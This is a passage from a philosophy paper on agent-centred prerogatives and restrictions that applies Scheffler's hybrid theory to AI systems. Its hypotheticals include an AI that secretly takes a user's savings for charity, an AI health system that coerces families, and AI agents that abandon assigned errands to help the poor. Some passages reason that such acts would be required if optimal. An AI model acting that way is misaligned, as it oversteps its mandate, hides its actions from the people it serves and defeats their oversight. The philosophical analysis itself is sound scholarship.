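With c at 2, a transfer causes a total loss of 12 units. If the charity does either 60 units of good or none, the transfer has a positive expected value whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent, which seems a low threshold for taking somebody's savings.

But the system has to find the cases in which a transfer would help, and these may be rare. Suppose it examines 2,000 accounts. In 20 of them, taking the savings would raise the total by 48 units. In the other 1,980 it would lower the total by 20 units, perhaps because the owner needs the money for medical treatment. If the system judges 95 per cent of each group correctly, it will find 19 of the 20 good cases but also mistake 99 of the bad ones for good. Its transfers will do 912 units of good and 1,980 units of harm.

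A system that accounted for its error rate would calculate that most of its proposed transfers were mistakes, and on its evidence none of them would be optimal. If it ignored its error rate, it could classify them all as optimal. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would find about 20 good cases and make about 20 mistakes, and the transfers would do more good than harm.

Force also makes some errors more likely. The hardest thing for the system to know is how much Sophie would lose. If her savings are her only chance of a career she has worked towards since childhood, s might be 70, and the transfer would do more harm than good. When people give voluntarily, those who would suffer most can decline. Sophie's refusal alone does not show that s is as high as 70, since at M = 10 she is permitted to refuse even if s is only 6. But the system could ask why she refused and learn something it had missed.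 If it acts secretly, it loses this information and is less likely to become accurate, because Sophie cannot point out a mistake when she does not know that anyone made a choice.

These are good reasons for even a very capable system to be reluctant to use force, and in practice they may rule out most transfers. But they depend on how often the system is wrong and how bad its mistakes are. If it became accurate enough, the theory would permit it to take the savings, however strongly Sophie objected.

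### Is a prerogative worth much if others may override it?

If the system takes her savings, Sophie still has no duty to give them away, but she has nothing left to pay for cello lessons. Several philosophers have argued that a prerogative with so little practical value cannot be the one we had reason to want.

Mack (2005), in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights*, uses this kind of argument to defend the "side-constraints" of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, which are agent-centred restrictions. Mack argues that the rationale for a prerogative is not satisfied unless others are also forbidden to suppress people's exercise of their prerogatives, even for the sake of the overall good. Applied to Sophie, the argument might go like this:

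1. The overall good should not settle whether Sophie has to give up her music, because she has a life of her own to lead.
2. For the same reason, nobody else should take her music away just because doing so would be best overall.
3. If others may take it away whenever that would be best overall, the overall good decides what happens to her music after all.
4. So the reason for giving her a prerogative is also a reason for forbidding others to suppress her exercise of it.

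A hybrid theorist can accept the first step and reject the second. Scheffler's case for the prerogative begins from people's disproportionate concern for their own projects, which he calls the independence of the personal point of view. He thinks a moral theory can respond to it in two ways, which he calls the maximization strategy and the liberation strategy. On the maximization strategy, the theory treats the success of people's projects as part of the good and requires everyone to act so that as many people as possible succeed. The prerogative comes from the liberation strategy, which frees each person from the demand that her acts and motives always be impartially best.

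Neither strategy gives Sophie a claim against the accountant. Under maximization, the loss of her career counts against taking her money, but he may still take it if more people will then be able to carry out their plans. Liberation frees her from a demand, and she is still free from it after he takes the money. Scheffler concludes that someone can accept his reason for a prerogative without having to accept restrictions. He calls this the independence thesis.

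He also considers the suggestion that restrictions would further protect the personal point of view by ensuring that people are not judged by an impersonal standard. He answers that if the accountant's own project is the general good, a restriction limits his project to protect Sophie's. Mack's supporters could reply that it limits both of them equally, since the accountant may still give away his own money and Sophie may not take his to pay for her lessons. This reply seems fair, but it relies on the idea that people's savings are theirs to control, which is not part of Scheffler's argument for the prerogative.

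Nozick defended a restriction on forcing people to make sacrifices by appealing to the separateness of persons. People often accept some pain or loss for a greater benefit to themselves, as when they go to the dentist. But if the accountant takes Sophie's money, she loses and other people gain, and there is no larger person, society, who experiences both. Nozick says that no one is entitled to force this on her. Scheffler replies that the people who would otherwise suffer are separate persons too. The poor also have only one life each, and nobody compensates them if Sophie keeps her savings. He also asks why one person may not be sacrificed to prevent the same thing from happening to five others, which is a difficulty for every restriction.

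In *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*, Mack tries to derive both agent-centred prerogatives and restrictions from one idea. This idea is supposed to explain why it is rational for people to pursue their own good and why they should limit the means they use against others, even when those limits do not serve their ends. If the derivation works, a hybrid theory accepts the prerogative but rejects restrictions that follow from the same starting point. Scheffler can reply that his starting point is narrower, since it concerns only what a moral theory should demand of agents.

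The disagreement therefore depends on why we want a prerogative. If we want it only because people should not be required to sacrifice too much, Scheffler's theory is enough. But Sophie presumably wants to play the cello, not just to avoid doing wrong if she plays it. If the prerogative is supposed to give people some control over their own lives, Mack is right that a permission is not enough.

Scheffler lists Larry Alexander, Kagan and Frances Kamm among the critics who hold something close to the view that anyone who accepts the prerogative must also accept restrictions. Alexander's 1987 paper endorses Kagan's complaint that the prerogative permits people to harm others for their own gain. The accountant gains nothing and his act is optimal, so this complaint would rule out his act only if it also supported a ban on optimal harm. Scheffler reports that Jonathan Bennett thought it "crazy"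 to suggest that the prerogative commits anyone to restrictions. In *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, Bennett questions whether the two are even significantly alike.

### Boran's arguments from rights and cooperation

Boran offers two further arguments that a prerogative depends on restrictions. One begins, like Scheffler's, with the fact that people have their own points of view. Having a point of view means having interests, and interests can be the basis of rights. Following Joel Feinberg, Boran takes some rights to be held against everyone, not just particular people. If Sophie has a right of this kind to direct her own life, everyone else has a duty to leave her room to do so. Since other people have the same right, anyone who claims a prerogative must also accept restrictions.

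This argument depends mainly on the step from interests to rights. Sophie has an interest in keeping her savings, but the people the charity would help have interests too, and theirs are probably more urgent. If interests are enough to create rights, these people might have a right to her money. Boran needs to explain why Sophie's interest supports a right against interference while theirs does not support a right to assistance. Boran also acknowledges wanting more from the prerogative than Scheffler, who looks for a plausible reason to permit people to pursue their projects. Boran wants to guarantee that they can, which does require restrictions on other people, but hybrid theorists never claimed to offer that guarantee.

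Conversely, if Sophie had a right that the accountant not take her savings, that would not settle whether she has a duty to give them away. Someone who accepted Ross's theory could say that the accountant must leave her savings alone and that she must donate them. Muñoz (2021) argues in *From rights to prerogatives* that familiar kinds of rights cannot be the basis of prerogatives. If so, a theory that protects Sophie with rights will still need something else to explain why she may refuse.

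Boran's other objection is that Scheffler considers each agent in isolation, when the results of using a prerogative often depend on what others do. Suppose that I burn wood in my garden and the smoke drifts into my neighbour's. He responds by taking up noisy carpentry outdoors. Each of us would prefer that we both stop, but fears losing out by stopping alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Boran describes the outcomes in words, but we can rank them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

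| | Neighbour restrains himself | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| I restrain myself | 3 for me, 3 for him | 1 for me, 4 for him |
| I do not | 4 for me, 1 for him | 2 for me, 2 for him |

If I light the fire, I gain 1 and my neighbour loses 2, whatever he does. Scheffler's rule permits this if M is at least 2, and it permits his carpentry for the same reason. If we both go ahead, we end up with 2 each when we could have had 3 each. Boran concludes that people who want to benefit from their prerogatives should agree to moral restrictions based on respect for one another.

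The argument gives a good reason for limiting what people may do for their own benefit. But with these numbers, restraint always raises the total by 1, so an act-consequentialist would also forbid the fire and the carpentry. To show that the neighbours need an agent-centred restriction, Boran would have to show that they should agree not to harm each other even when harm would be best overall. The accountant's case is like this, because taking Sophie's savings raises the total.

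Whether people would agree to forbid such transfers as well depends on who takes part in the agreement and what they know about their own position. Sophie would agree, since she has savings and expects to gain nothing from the transfer. The people the charity helps would not, unless they received something in return. If nobody knew whether they would be rich or poor, they might all prefer to allow transfers in which one person loses 10 and others gain 60.

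It also depends on their power. The neighbours have a reason to cooperate because each can make the other's life unpleasant. An AI system that can take Sophie's savings without her noticing has little to fear from her and would gain nothing by promising not to take them.

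## Does forbidding harm for personal gain also forbid drastic acts for the general good?

Scheffler's prerogative permits some people to harm others for their own profit, even when this makes the outcome worse overall. Several critics have thought that this alone refutes the hybrid theory. A small change to the prerogative would forbid such harm, but it would still permit Sophie's accountant to take her savings, because he takes them to benefit other people.

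### Kagan's rich uncle

Kagan asks whether an agent-centred prerogative would let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Most people believe that you need not spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. A prerogative that permits you to keep the money seems to permit the killing too, even though your uncle loses far more than you gain, since you weigh a death against $10,000 in both cases.

Suppose that $10,000 is worth 10 units to you and that a life is worth 1,000. If you keep your money rather than save the stranger, you are 10 better off and others are 1,000 worse off, so the rule permits this only if M is at least 100. Killing your uncle also leaves you 10 better off and others 1,000 worse off, so the rule permits it under the same condition. No value of M therefore gives the ordinary verdict that you may keep your money but may not kill your uncle.

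Scheffler calls this feature of his rule the symmetry condition. If you may allow a harm to avoid a certain cost, then, other things equal, you may also inflict a harm of the same size to avoid that cost. He calls a prerogative with this feature a pure-cost prerogative, because it depends only on the size of the losses and not on who causes them. It makes a hybrid theory more permissive than act-consequentialism, which would forbid killing two strangers to save yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you may kill them if you may save your own life rather than theirs and killing is no worse than letting die.

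A small M is enough to permit smaller harms. Boran imagines that Sophie poisons a rival cellist the night before an orchestra audition, making him ill for a few days. The two are equally talented, so the orchestra loses nothing. If Sophie gains 10 and her rival loses 15, an M of 1.5 permits the poisoning.

Kagan's complaint concerns only harms that make the outcome worse. He mentions in passing that Scheffler "readily permits optimal harmings", but unsurprisingly does not press the point. As Kagan (1991) explains in *Précis of The limits of morality*, his book attacks both the belief that there are limits to the sacrifices morality requires and the belief that some acts are wrong even if they promote the overall good. For a consequentialist, the uncle case is a reason not to adopt a prerogative at all, whereas other critics use the same objection to argue that a prerogative needs accompanying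 restrictions.

### Does killing pay?

Scheffler accepts the symmetry condition but denies that Kagan's two cases are symmetrical. In one, you kill your uncle, and in the other, a stranger dies in some unspecified way. A fairer comparison is between killing your uncle for $10,000 and refusing to pay $10,000 to stop somebody else from murdering him. It is less obvious that you may keep your money in the second case. But Scheffler doesn't rely on this objection, because he assumes that Kagan could find a better-matched pair.

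His main point is that an agent's costs include more than money. People usually mind losing what they have more than missing out on something new. An inheritance obtained by murder also brings fear, shame and the risk of prison. If these cost you 8 units, killing your uncle leaves you only 2 better off, and the rule permits it only if M is at least 500. If M is at least 100 but less than 500, you may keep your $10,000 but may not kill to inherit that much. If the fear and shame cost you more than 10, the rule forbids the killing at every M.

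Most harms would not benefit the person who does them. Scheffler observes that preventing deaths from starvation in distant countries would take a lot of money, whereas we lose nothing by not sending poisoned food there. Being permitted to keep the money therefore doesn't make it permissible to send the poison. Scheffler is right, and his point rules out many of the harms that the symmetry condition seemed to allow, but it doesn't settle Kagan's case, in which the agent profits from the harm.

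Killing for personal gain is most profitable for someone who can kill without qualms. If he is also confident of not being caught, he gains the full 10 units, and an M of 100 permits the murder. The theory then seems, as Scheffler puts the objection, to "reward psychopathy", since it forbids the killing only to people with scruples. People may recoil from killing because they were brought up to believe that it is worse than letting die. A society that accepted a hybrid theory might stop believing this, and its members, with fewer scruples, would then have less to lose by killing.

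Scheffler gives three answers. First, our horror of killing may be natural, and ordinary morality may appeal to us partly because it fits that horror. Second, prison and ostracism are bad for a murderer whatever he feels. Third, a murderer's lack of qualms does not show that killing is in his interest.

Mulgan finds the last of these puzzling. It might mean that anyone who can kill without remorse is in a bad psychological state. But such a person is already in that state, so this gives him no reason to forgo the money. Or it might mean that killing is bad for the killer, however he feels about it. Mulgan thinks it is hard to see why killing should be intrinsically bad for the killer without being intrinsically bad, and if it is intrinsically bad, the theory should forbid it for that reason.

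The reply is also problematic for people with ordinary feelings. Suppose the nephew would inherit $1 million from his uncle, which would benefit him by 300 units, and that remorse and the risk of prison would reduce that benefit by 100. His net gain is 200, so an M of only 5 would permit the murder. Remorse would have to outweigh any inheritance to block every such case, and Mulgan doubts that it always does, especially when the victim is a stranger.

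Even where the reply gives the right verdict, it gives an odd reason for it. As Mulgan says, the main objection to killing your uncle is surely not that it would be bad for you. The proposal to drop the ranking condition had the same fault, because it protected the families only for the doctor's sake.

### What if killing for profit were common?

Scheffler's other reply is that routine killing for profit would be worse for everyone else than the usual failure to spend large sums on saving strangers. Life would resemble Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all, whereas the failure to save strangers, though its results are bad, is already common. The difficulty, as with the secret transfers, is that no single act has the consequences of the whole practice.

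Scheffler mentions several ways to avoid this. The theory could adopt a rule against all non-optimal harm, on the ground that its benefits to everyone outweigh the losses to people who would have profited from such harm. It could treat that rule as a rule of thumb, with exceptions for harms that clearly do little damage. Or it could keep assessing acts one by one and expect the worst harms to fail the test anyway. Only the first option bans killing for profit completely, and Scheffler admits he has not worked out how to balance an agent's interests against everyone else's at the level of rules.

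Scheffler's argument favours the rule "harm people only when it is optimal" over "harm people whenever the pure-cost prerogative allows it". But if we assess rules, we also have to consider a third, "never harm people", which might do better than both because people make mistakes about what is optimal. Suppose that in 100 cases people sincerely judge that a harmful act would be best. In 60 of them they are right, and each act does 10 units of good. In the other 40 they are wrong, and each act does 20 units of damage. The acts then do 600 units of good and 800 of damage, so a complete ban would have a better outcome.

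This would forbid drastic acts for the general good, including the 60 that were optimal. Scheffler notes that some consequentialists began to assess rules partly because they worried about a general practice of harming people for the overall good. A hybrid theorist who followed them could no longer claim that the best act is always permissible. The ban would also depend on the error rate. If people were right in 80 cases out of 100, their acts would do 800 units of good and 400 of damage, so a rule permitting optimal harm would have better results than the ban.

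### The no-harm prerogative

Scheffler also considers changing the prerogative rather than looking for hidden costs. The new version lets people give their own interests extra weight only if they do not harm others in pursuit of non-optimal ends. He calls this a no-harm prerogative, but says the name is not quite accurate because a full version would also cover non-optimal lies, thefts and similar acts.

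The no-harm prerogative in effect sets M to 1 for harmful acts, so that only optimal ones are permitted, and leaves it higher for all other acts. You may still keep your $10,000 when it could save a stranger, because keeping it harms nobody in the relevant sense. But you may not kill your uncle for the same sum, and Sophie may not poison her rival, however large M is for other acts, because leaving the victim alone would have a better outcome.

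Mulgan remarks that the new version is, if anything, more demanding than the old one, since it removes permissions and adds none. He adds that a defender could make up for this because, once killing for profit is forbidden, M can be set as high as we like for people who merely fail to help.

The no-harm prerogative forbids some drastic acts that the pure-cost version permits. When M is 10, for example, the pure-cost prerogative lets the doctor lock the infected families in to spare herself the expense of nurses, but the no-harm prerogative forbids this whatever the value of M.

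At M = 10, Scheffler's test forbids the doctor from only persuading the families to stay at home, because locking them in would do much more good for a small extra sacrifice. But if the theory forbids her to lock them in, it would be absurd to forbid persuasion because she could lock them in. The rule therefore needs a further adjustment. It should first exclude all non-optimal harms and then apply Scheffler's test to the remaining acts. The doctor may then stay out, persuade the families or pay for the nurses.

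### Edward's three options

Scheffler explains the no-harm prerogative with the case of Edward, who has three options. Option A is what he would most like to do. It has the worst outcome, but it harms nobody and doesn't give his own interests more weight than a hybrid theory allows. Option B has a better outcome than A, but it would require him to make some sacrifice and to harm someone. Option C has the best outcome and harms nobody, but it would require an extraordinary sacrifice from him.

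Scheffler gives no further details, so suppose a river is about to flood Edward's village. He can stay indoors and move his furniture upstairs (A). He can spend the night cutting through the river bank beside his neighbour's farm, which would ruin the neighbour but save half the village (B). Or he can cut through the bank beside his own farm, which would save the whole village but leave him with nothing (C). The figures for everyone else include the neighbour.

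| Option | Edward | Everyone else | Total | Harms someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay indoors | 50 | 100 | 150 | No |
| B: flood the neighbour | 40 | 150 | 190 | Yes |
| C: flood his own farm | 0 | 300 | 300 | No |

With M at 10, the pure-cost prerogative permits all three. The no-harm prerogative permits A and C and forbids B.

Scheffler counts B as harm for personal gain because he takes the relevant comparison to be with C. By flooding his neighbour instead of himself, Edward gains 40 units but makes the outcome worse overall. This seems a fair description, even though Edward would be better off staying indoors, because he would be making his neighbour bear a loss that he could have borne himself.

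But the neighbour's protection depends entirely on C being available. If Edward had no land by the river, B would be the best thing he could do, and he would be free to ruin his neighbour. The neighbour would lose just as much, and would have done nothing to make harming him more justified.

Edward could also avoid the ban while C is available by appealing to Pummer's conditional permissions, which we used to defend the doctor who stops at persuasion. Under these permissions, we set aside the best act if the agent is not going to do it. If Edward refuses to flood his own farm, we set C aside and B is the best remaining act, so he would have a conditional permission to flood his neighbour. A supporter of the no-harm prerogative should therefore say that conditional permissions do not extend to harmful acts. Otherwise, people could acquire permission to harm others by being unwilling to make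 sacrifices themselves.

Scheffler adds that the verdicts would be the same if C also required Edward to harm someone. Suppose a tenant lives in a cottage on Edward's farm and would lose everything in the flood. If C still has the highest total after counting the tenant's loss, Edward may flood the farm and ruin his tenant to save the whole village, even though he may not ruin his neighbour to save half of it.

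### What the repair leaves in place

The no-harm prerogative lets people give extra weight to their own interests, except when deciding whether to harm others. A person who harms others because it is best overall doesn't rely on that extra weight, so the exception doesn't affect him. For harmful acts, a theory with this prerogative therefore permits exactly what act-consequentialism permits.

Suppose that the uncle has $100,000 and that his nephew would give all of it to a charity, which could use it to save ten strangers. Killing the uncle would end one life and save ten, so others would gain 9,000 units on balance. The nephew would lose 500 through remorse and the risk of prison. If he has no better option, killing his uncle is optimal, and the no-harm prerogative permits it. If he meant to keep $10,000 for himself, one more stranger would die, so the act would no longer be optimal and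 the theory would forbid it.

He may even have a duty to kill his uncle. If he refuses, he avoids losing 500 units but others lose 9,000, so he is free to refuse only if M is at least 18. The no-harm prerogative does not give him that freedom, because it only removes permissions to do harm. Raising M enough would let him refuse, but it would not make the killing wrong.

Scheffler distinguishes his proposal from a view that Kagan calls "neo-moderate" and describes, without holding it, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). This view forbids harm that makes things worse overall and permits any harm that makes them better. Kagan describes the prohibition as having a threshold of zero, since any net improvement is enough to lift it. Scheffler instead requires a harmful act to be the best one available.

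If improvement means a better outcome than would follow from doing nothing, the four positions compare as follows.

| View | Kill the uncle to keep $10,000 | Edward floods his neighbour | Harm that is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-cost prerogative | Permitted if M is at least 100 | Permitted if M is at least 3.75 | Permitted |
| No-harm prerogative | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Neo-moderate view | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
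| Restriction on harming | Forbidden | Forbidden below the threshold | Forbidden below the threshold |

The neo-moderate view permits many more drastic acts. With either kind of prerogative, Scheffler's rule forbids the doctor to have armed men confine the whole town, because locking in only the infected families is better and requires no greater sacrifice from her. The neo-moderate view permits it because it does more good than staying at home. To justify a drastic act on that view, one need only show that it is better than doing nothing, without considering gentler alternatives.

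All three views without a full restriction permit optimal harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overlooks this possibility when it discusses Kagan's objection. It concludes that a theory which sometimes releases people from doing what is best must also sometimes forbid them to do it. That doesn't follow, because forbidding only harm that doesn't bring about the best outcome is enough to rule out the nephew's killing for $10,000. Boran similarly suggests that the way to stop Sophie from poisoning her rival is to impose agent-centred restrictions, but the weaker ban would also stop her.

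### Is the weaker ban stable?

Scheffler's 1977 doctoral dissertation contained the no-harm prerogative. He replaced it with the pure-cost version in his book because he had become convinced that nobody could consistently accept the no-harm prerogative without also accepting restrictions. Kagan made a similar charge against the neo-moderate view in his dissertation, but left that charge out of *The Limits of Morality*.

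Suppose two people would each gain 10 units while someone else lost 1,000, one by killing and the other by failing to rescue. The no-harm prerogative forbids only the killing. Since the gains and losses are the same, killing must be worse for some other reason, at least when people do it for their own benefit. But that reason, such as the victim's right to his life, presumably also applies when the killer is acting for the general good. If so, it supports a restriction. Anyone who doubts that restrictions can be justified, as Scheffler does, should have the same doubts about a ban on killing for personal gain.

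Scheffler now thinks that the charge fails. The charge is that no reason could support the weaker ban without also supporting restrictions, so one possible counterexample would refute it, and he offers two. The first is the argument about general practices. Someone could consistently believe that a practice of harming for gain would be disastrous and that harm is permissible when it is for the best. The second is that prohibitions on harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit our ordinary sense of what people are responsible for. Since a hybrid theory has to permit some non-optimal acts and forbid others, these are sensible grounds for drawing the line at harm, though they do not show that there is anything wrong with harm that makes things go best.

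This shows that the weaker ban is consistent, but it is less clear that either reason favours it over a restriction. "Do not harm people" is easier to teach than "Do not harm people unless no other available act would have a better outcome", because anyone using the exception has to compare the outcomes of all her options. If ease of teaching matters, it seems to favour the simpler rule, which is a restriction. Mulgan has a related worry. Scheffler brings in these practical considerations only after the duty to do what is best and the prerogative are in place. Mulgan asks how we can be sure that considerations strong enough to support a ban at that stage would not have supported a restriction if we had considered them earlier.

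Scheffler briefly gives a better argument. Restrictions seem paradoxical because they forbid one harm even when it would prevent five others just like it. The weaker ban, which allows optimal harms, avoids this problem, since a harm that prevented five others and had no further effects would be optimal. So one could believe that harming is worse than allowing harm, object to harming for profit on that basis, and still think it makes no sense to forbid a harm that reduces the total number of harms.

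This seems to me the most promising defence of the no-harm prerogative, but it does not cover every optimal harm. The nephew who kills for charity is saving people from poverty, and the doctor is saving people from a disease, so neither is preventing other killings. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die still has to explain why it is permissible to kill one person to save ten others from dying of natural causes.

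The ban may also be too strict in one kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has been thrown off a cliff and will crush you unless you vaporize him with a ray gun. He is not to blame, but many people think you may save yourself, and philosophers such as Jonathan Quong explain this by the special weight you may give to your own life. Now suppose that two innocent men, tied together, are falling towards you, and that they will crush you but survive unless you kill them. Killing them would save one life but end two, so it is not optimal, and the no-harm prerogative forbids it. Anyone who thinks you may still defend yourself must let the extra weight count in favour of some harmful acts, and then explain why it does not count in favour of killing the uncle.

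Scheffler does not claim to have explained this, and he acknowledges that his argument for a prerogative does not settle which form it should take. The argument is equally compatible with an egoist version, under which everyone may always put their own interests first. In his book he left open what is wrong with egoism, and he says that readers unpersuaded by his two reasons can likewise leave open why a prerogative should exclude non-optimal harm. He can leave these questions open because he values hybrid theories mainly as a challenge to their rivals. Consequentialists have to explain why morality should be wholly impartial, and defenders of common sense have to explain what justifies restrictions.

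Scheffler also cannot settle the matter by pointing out that it is obviously wrong for the nephew to kill his uncle for $10,000. He concedes that restrictions have considerable intuitive appeal too, but he has refused to accept them on that basis. Most people would be just as sure that the nephew may not kill his uncle for charity.

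## Does an agent with no interests of its own have a prerogative?

The nephew is at least free to refuse to kill his uncle for charity if M is high enough, because he would lose something by killing him. If an agent felt no remorse, feared no prison and had nothing else to lose, Scheffler's rule would require it to kill the uncle however high M was.

### When the best act costs the agent nothing

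Suppose an AI system runs the health service in the town with the outbreak. Like the doctor, it can stay out, persuade the infected families to stay home, or lock them in. Each act is as good or bad for everyone else as it was in the doctor's case, but the system has no interests, so no act is better or worse for it than any other.

| Act | System | Everyone else | Others' loss compared with coercing | M times the system's saving |
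|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Persuade | 0 | 130 | 50 | 0 |
| Coerce | 0 | 180 | – | – |

A prerogative permits a worse act only if the loss to others is no more than M times what the agent saves by choosing it. The system has no interests of its own, so it saves nothing, and no finite M permits it to choose a worse act. At M = 10 the doctor could stay at home, but the system must still lock the families in.

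The result would be the same if the system received 7 units whichever act it chose, because it would still save nothing by staying out. Others would lose 80 units if it stayed out rather than coerced, so at M = 10 it would be free to stay out only if doing so saved it at least 8 units. If it saved only 1, M would have to be at least 80.

A hybrid theory therefore has the same implications as act-consequentialism for an agent that never has anything at stake. Adopting the no-harm prerogative makes no difference, because it only removes permissions. The agent may choose between acts that tie for best, but otherwise every drastic act is either required or forbidden.

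This has one good effect. At M = 10, the pure-cost prerogative let the doctor lock the families in to avoid paying for nurses. The system would have to hire them, because it has no expense of its own to avoid and, even if the town paid the 2 units, hiring nurses would leave everyone else with 188 rather than 180.

But the health system also loses the doctor's freedom to decline. Some doctors would stay at home out of laziness or dislike of force, and their reluctance would spare the families when the case for coercion rested on a mistake. Sophie's account manager likewise lacks this freedom, so it must secretly take her savings if that is optimal.

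### The shopping that never gets done

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers have discovered the correct moral theory, T, and that every AI system follows it. A system sent to do the Jones family's weekly shopping never returns, and neither does any other system sent on such an errand. They are all building wells, distributing medical supplies and weaving mosquito nets for the world's poorest people. According to T, an agent without moral standing must always help those in greatest need rather than do everyday tasks for the relatively privileged.

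Baum says little else about T, but Scheffler's rule would give the same result. Suppose the shopping is worth 5 units to the Joneses, treated as a single agent, and the same hours of work would be worth 40 to the poor. If the Joneses do their own shopping, they save 5 and others lose 40, so the rule permits it if M is at least 8. If the system does the shopping, it saves nothing for itself, and everyone else, including the Joneses, is 35 worse off in total. So at M = 10, the rule permits the Joneses to do the shopping but forbids the system from doing it.

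### What is the prerogative for?

Denying the system a prerogative that the Joneses have need not be arbitrary, because Scheffler defends the prerogative as a response to people's disproportionate concern for their own projects. He adds that people do not typically act from the concerns that a being who really occupied the impersonal standpoint might have.

An AI system built only to improve overall outcomes might come close to having no interests of its own. If it cared about each thing in strict proportion to its impartial value, a requirement to bring about the best outcome would not conflict with anything it cared about. Scheffler's argument would then give no reason to exempt it from that requirement. The families behind the locked doors could still complain that the theory permits too much.

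Other systems might be less impartial, so we need to ask what an agent must have before the argument applies to it. Scheffler's formula requires interests, because it measures how much an act damages the agent's interests. His rationale requires projects that the agent cares about disproportionately. People usually have both. A route planner has neither. It has a goal in the thin sense that it searches for the shortest route, but a closed road isn't bad for it, though it may be bad for the driver.

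Bennett says that Scheffler is defending a "morality of personal concerns" rather than of self-interest, because the prerogative covers whatever the agent naturally wants. This can include another person's well-being, even at the expense of the general good and of the agent's own interests in the narrow sense. A father, for example, may use his prerogative for his daughter's sake. Likewise, a machine would not have to be selfish to have a prerogative. If it really wanted the Joneses to have their groceries, that would be a personal concern.

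Bennett also considers a difficulty that Frances Howard pointed out to him. Compare two permissions:

- You need not always do what is best when there is something else you want to do more.
- You need not always do what is best.

An agent that wants nothing could use an unqualified permission not to do what is best, but it could never use one that applies only when it wants to do something else more. The condition about wants therefore makes a difference at least for such an agent. For people, the two permissions seem to have the same practical effect, since any sane person who does not do what is best will do something she wants to do more.

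Bennett suggests that Scheffler could avoid the difficulty by requiring the agent to want the alternative *much* more. This limit is sensible for people, but it would have the odd result that a developer could give an artificial agent permission to neglect the poor by training it to want groceries more intensely. Bennett also contrasts what we naturally want with what we want once we have adjusted our wills to morality. This contrast is hard to draw for a system if the same training produced both its concern for groceries and its concern for doing right.

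### Could a machine have something to lose?

Whether a machine could have interests depends partly on what well-being is. If well-being consists of pleasant experiences, a machine without feelings has no well-being. Scheffler rejects that view and follows Rawls, who holds that a person's good consists in successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, which need not aim at pleasure.

In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use Rawls's later work to argue that a machine without feelings could be a person. Rawls counted someone as a person, for political purposes, if she had a sense of justice and could form, revise and pursue a conception of her own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feelings. An artist devoted to her work and unconcerned with her own happiness still has a conception of what it would mean for her life to go well. They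 think a machine could have one too if it could give a stable account of its values and attachments, revise that account, and reliably act on it.

They also require persistence. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might have feelings in that time, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. They do not believe current AI systems have Rawls's two capacities, and they expect future systems to acquire these only if developers deliberately build them in.

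In *Agential value*, Delon takes the less demanding view that all agents have welfare, whether or not they are sentient. This is controversial. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that some people think satisfying desires matters only for conscious beings, while others think it also matters for non-conscious ones.

These arguments must show that a machine that pursues something also loses something when it fails. A sceptic can accept that a machine reliably follows a plan it describes as its own good, and still say that the plan's failure is bad only for the people who wanted it to succeed. Scheffler's account of well-being makes this objection harder to defend, because it identifies a person's good with the success of her plan. But he proposed the account for human beings, and it may be appealing partly because they have feelings about how their plans turn out.

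If we are unsure whether a system has interests, we might weight its possible loss by the probability that it has them. Suppose the health system would lose 10 units by coercing the families if it had interests. At M = 10, it would be permitted to refrain only if that probability were at least 80 per cent. A slight chance that a system has interests would therefore rarely release it from a duty to do a great deal of good.

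### Would moral status be enough?

One might try to give the machine a prerogative on other grounds. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Lazar bases permissions to do less than the best on the agent's moral status. Lazar argues that if someone had to accept a loss of X units whenever this would give another person X + 1, she would be a "mere site" for the realization of value. But she herself matters, not just her well-being, so she may sometimes refuse.

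Lazar thinks that rational agency is the most likely basis of moral status, so a rational machine might have moral status even if it had no interests. But in Lazar's argument, moral status protects people from having to make sacrifices, and a machine without interests would not be making one. Lazar also accepts that we must help others when we can do so easily, and for this machine every rescue would be easy. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, Lazar (2020) also argues that people are entitled to a say over how their interests are used because they own those interests. This argument would not cover a machine that had no interests to own.

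A more radical response is to deny that anyone has a general duty to promote the good. The machine would then need no prerogative, because it would have no such duty to be released from. Lazar rejects this view. Most opponents of consequentialism accept that killing one person can be permissible if it saves a large enough number, and Lazar finds it implausible that the well-being of so many people could justify a killing but could never require anyone to bear even a small cost. This seems right, and the argument is even stronger for an agent that would bear no cost at all.

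### Acting on someone else's prerogative

Perhaps a system could use a prerogative that belongs to someone else. Scheffler makes three proposals about governments, which, like such a system, have no lives of their own. He does not discuss AI, but we can apply each proposal to a system that acts for a user or a developer.

One view is that governments have no prerogative, because a hybrid theory departs from consequentialism only to protect the integrity of individual persons. If AI systems are like governments in this respect, they must leave the Joneses without groceries.

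If governments may favour their own citizens, that permission mirrors each citizen's prerogative to favour himself. Scheffler compares this prerogative with Nagel's claim that states may favour their own populations, though not if this harms the rest of the world too much. An AI system might similarly give extra weight to its users' interests. If its users were the Joneses, and it gave their interests at least eight times the weight of other people's, it would be permitted to do their shopping.

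But it is less clear whom an AI system may favour. Its developer, its user and the people it affects are often different parties, and they may want different things. Suppose the health system gives ten times the usual weight to the infected families. Locking them in rather than persuading them would harm them by 40 units and benefit the rest of the town by 90. Since 90 is less than ten times 40, the system may stop at persuasion. If it gives the extra weight to the rest of the town instead, it must lock the families in.

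Scheffler's remaining proposal, in which citizens delegate their own prerogatives to a government, seems the best model for a personal assistant. The citizens may not instruct the government to give their interests more weight than they may give those interests themselves. At M = 10 the Joneses may put their groceries ahead of the wells, so they may send a machine to buy the groceries. A developer's owners could likewise delegate their own prerogatives to the company, but they could not give it an additional prerogative of its own.

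Baum offers a similar solution to the shopping case. Morality probably does not require people to be saints, and it may let them keep some spare income instead of giving it all to charity. An AI system is not a moral agent, and Baum does not expect it to become one in the foreseeable future. It is a tool that belongs to a person, so it may be permissible to design it to give proportionate weight to its owner's goals.

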